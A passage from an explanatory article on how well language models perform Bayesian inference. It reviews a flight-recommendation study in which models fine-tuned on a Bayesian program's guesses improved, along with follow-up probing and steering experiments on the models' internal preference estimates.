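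A language model can make such judgements and leave the rest to software. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) has a language model turn an informal description of a problem into many formal probability models. Software then works out what each probability model implies given the data and takes a weighted average of the results. Averaging protects against a single bad model, but not against a wrong assumption that all of them share.

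Software also cannot check a model's starting beliefs. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models often started with a biased expectation about a coin. A calculator given that expectation would reproduce the error exactly.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra training can improve the beliefs themselves. A language model acts as a travel assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences about these four features are the hidden state, which stays fixed and has 624 possible values.

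The researchers compared the language models with a program that follows Bayes' rule. It starts with all 624 sets of preferences equally likely and removes those that would have led to a different choice. It then averages the remaining preferences and recommends the flight that suits them best. After five rounds it got 81% of new choices right, against 33% for random guessing.

Models without the extra training did much worse. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B were each right 37% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 42%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51% and Llama 3 70B 58%. Most of them improved little after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, such models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

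Telling Gemma 2 9B to think step by step barely helped, raising its accuracy from 37% to 39% in tests by Qiu and colleagues. Playing thirty rounds instead of five left it at 37%. Gemma 2 is an older model without special training in written reasoning, so the result may not apply to current models. It contrasts with the coin experiment, where the useful thing to write down was just a count. Here the model has to work out which preferences could explain the user's choices.

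Gemma had trouble using the user's preferences as well as inferring them. When the prompt included the Bayesian program's estimate of those preferences, Gemma was still right only 38% of the time. Using the estimate requires weighing four features of each flight and comparing the totals, so weak arithmetic may well have contributed.

To separate this step from the beliefs, the researchers asked each model to estimate the user's preferences and had a program choose the flight from those estimates. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48%, GPT-4.1 Mini's from 42% to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51% to 57%, but lowered Qwen's from 37% to 34%. Exact calculation closed about a quarter of the gap between Gemma and the Bayesian program. Most of the rest probably comes from inaccurate beliefs, although a model's stated beliefs may not include everything it has inferred.

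Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on 6,240 conversations. In one version of the training data, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

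| Task and model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
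| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so the gains there are not very surprising. The shopping task uses descriptions of real products and a much larger range of preferences, so gains on it are better evidence that the models learned something general about inferring what a user wants.

Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses works better than training on the right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user will choose, so the right answer is partly noise to the model. The Bayesian guess is easier to learn from because it depends only on what the assistant has seen. With unlimited data, both kinds of training should lead to good beliefs, since the best predictor of the user's choices also follows Bayes' rule. The difference is in how easily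 training finds that solution, which was also the problem for the networks that failed to learn multiplication from answers alone.

In a further test, 500 people played the user. Their choices sometimes contradicted the preferences they had stated, and every assistant did worse than with simulated users. This time, the models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the Bayesian program. A likely reason is that the program, though its calculations were exact, wrongly assumed that people always choose consistently. It rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with even one choice, so a single careless choice can permanently eliminate the true set.

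### What the training changed inside the model

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) retested the same trained models. Gemma agreed with the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time after training on the program's guesses, and 69% after training on correct answers. This confirms the earlier result but is not an independent replication, because no new models were trained and two of the paper's five authors also worked on the original study.

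They then used probes to read the model's estimates of the user's preferences from its activations. The probes could read these estimates starting in the middle layers of both trained models, and were more accurate on the one trained on Bayesian guesses. The untrained model showed no such pattern, so the probes were not simply computing the preferences themselves.

To check whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues shifted the activations towards those for a user with a particular strong preference. They then scored how well the new recommendations matched those the changed belief implied, where chance would score 50%. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

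The researchers also gave the beliefs from the probes to the Bayesian program, which calculated the best flight. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, this raised agreement with the ideal recommendation only from 84% to 86%. This model was therefore almost as good as the program at choosing a flight from its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs or from the probes' reading of them. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so this model was worse at choosing a flight from its beliefs.

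The models became better at inferring a hidden state even though the training data contained no arithmetic exercises and no written probabilities. Neither study reports whether they also became better at adding or multiplying, which would be the most direct test of a shared cause. Kasliwal's results suggest that such a benefit is not automatic, at least in tiny networks. When training returned to addition and subtraction, accuracy on sums of up to three digits rose from 93% to 99%, but accuracy on division by a single digit fell from 86.7% to zero.
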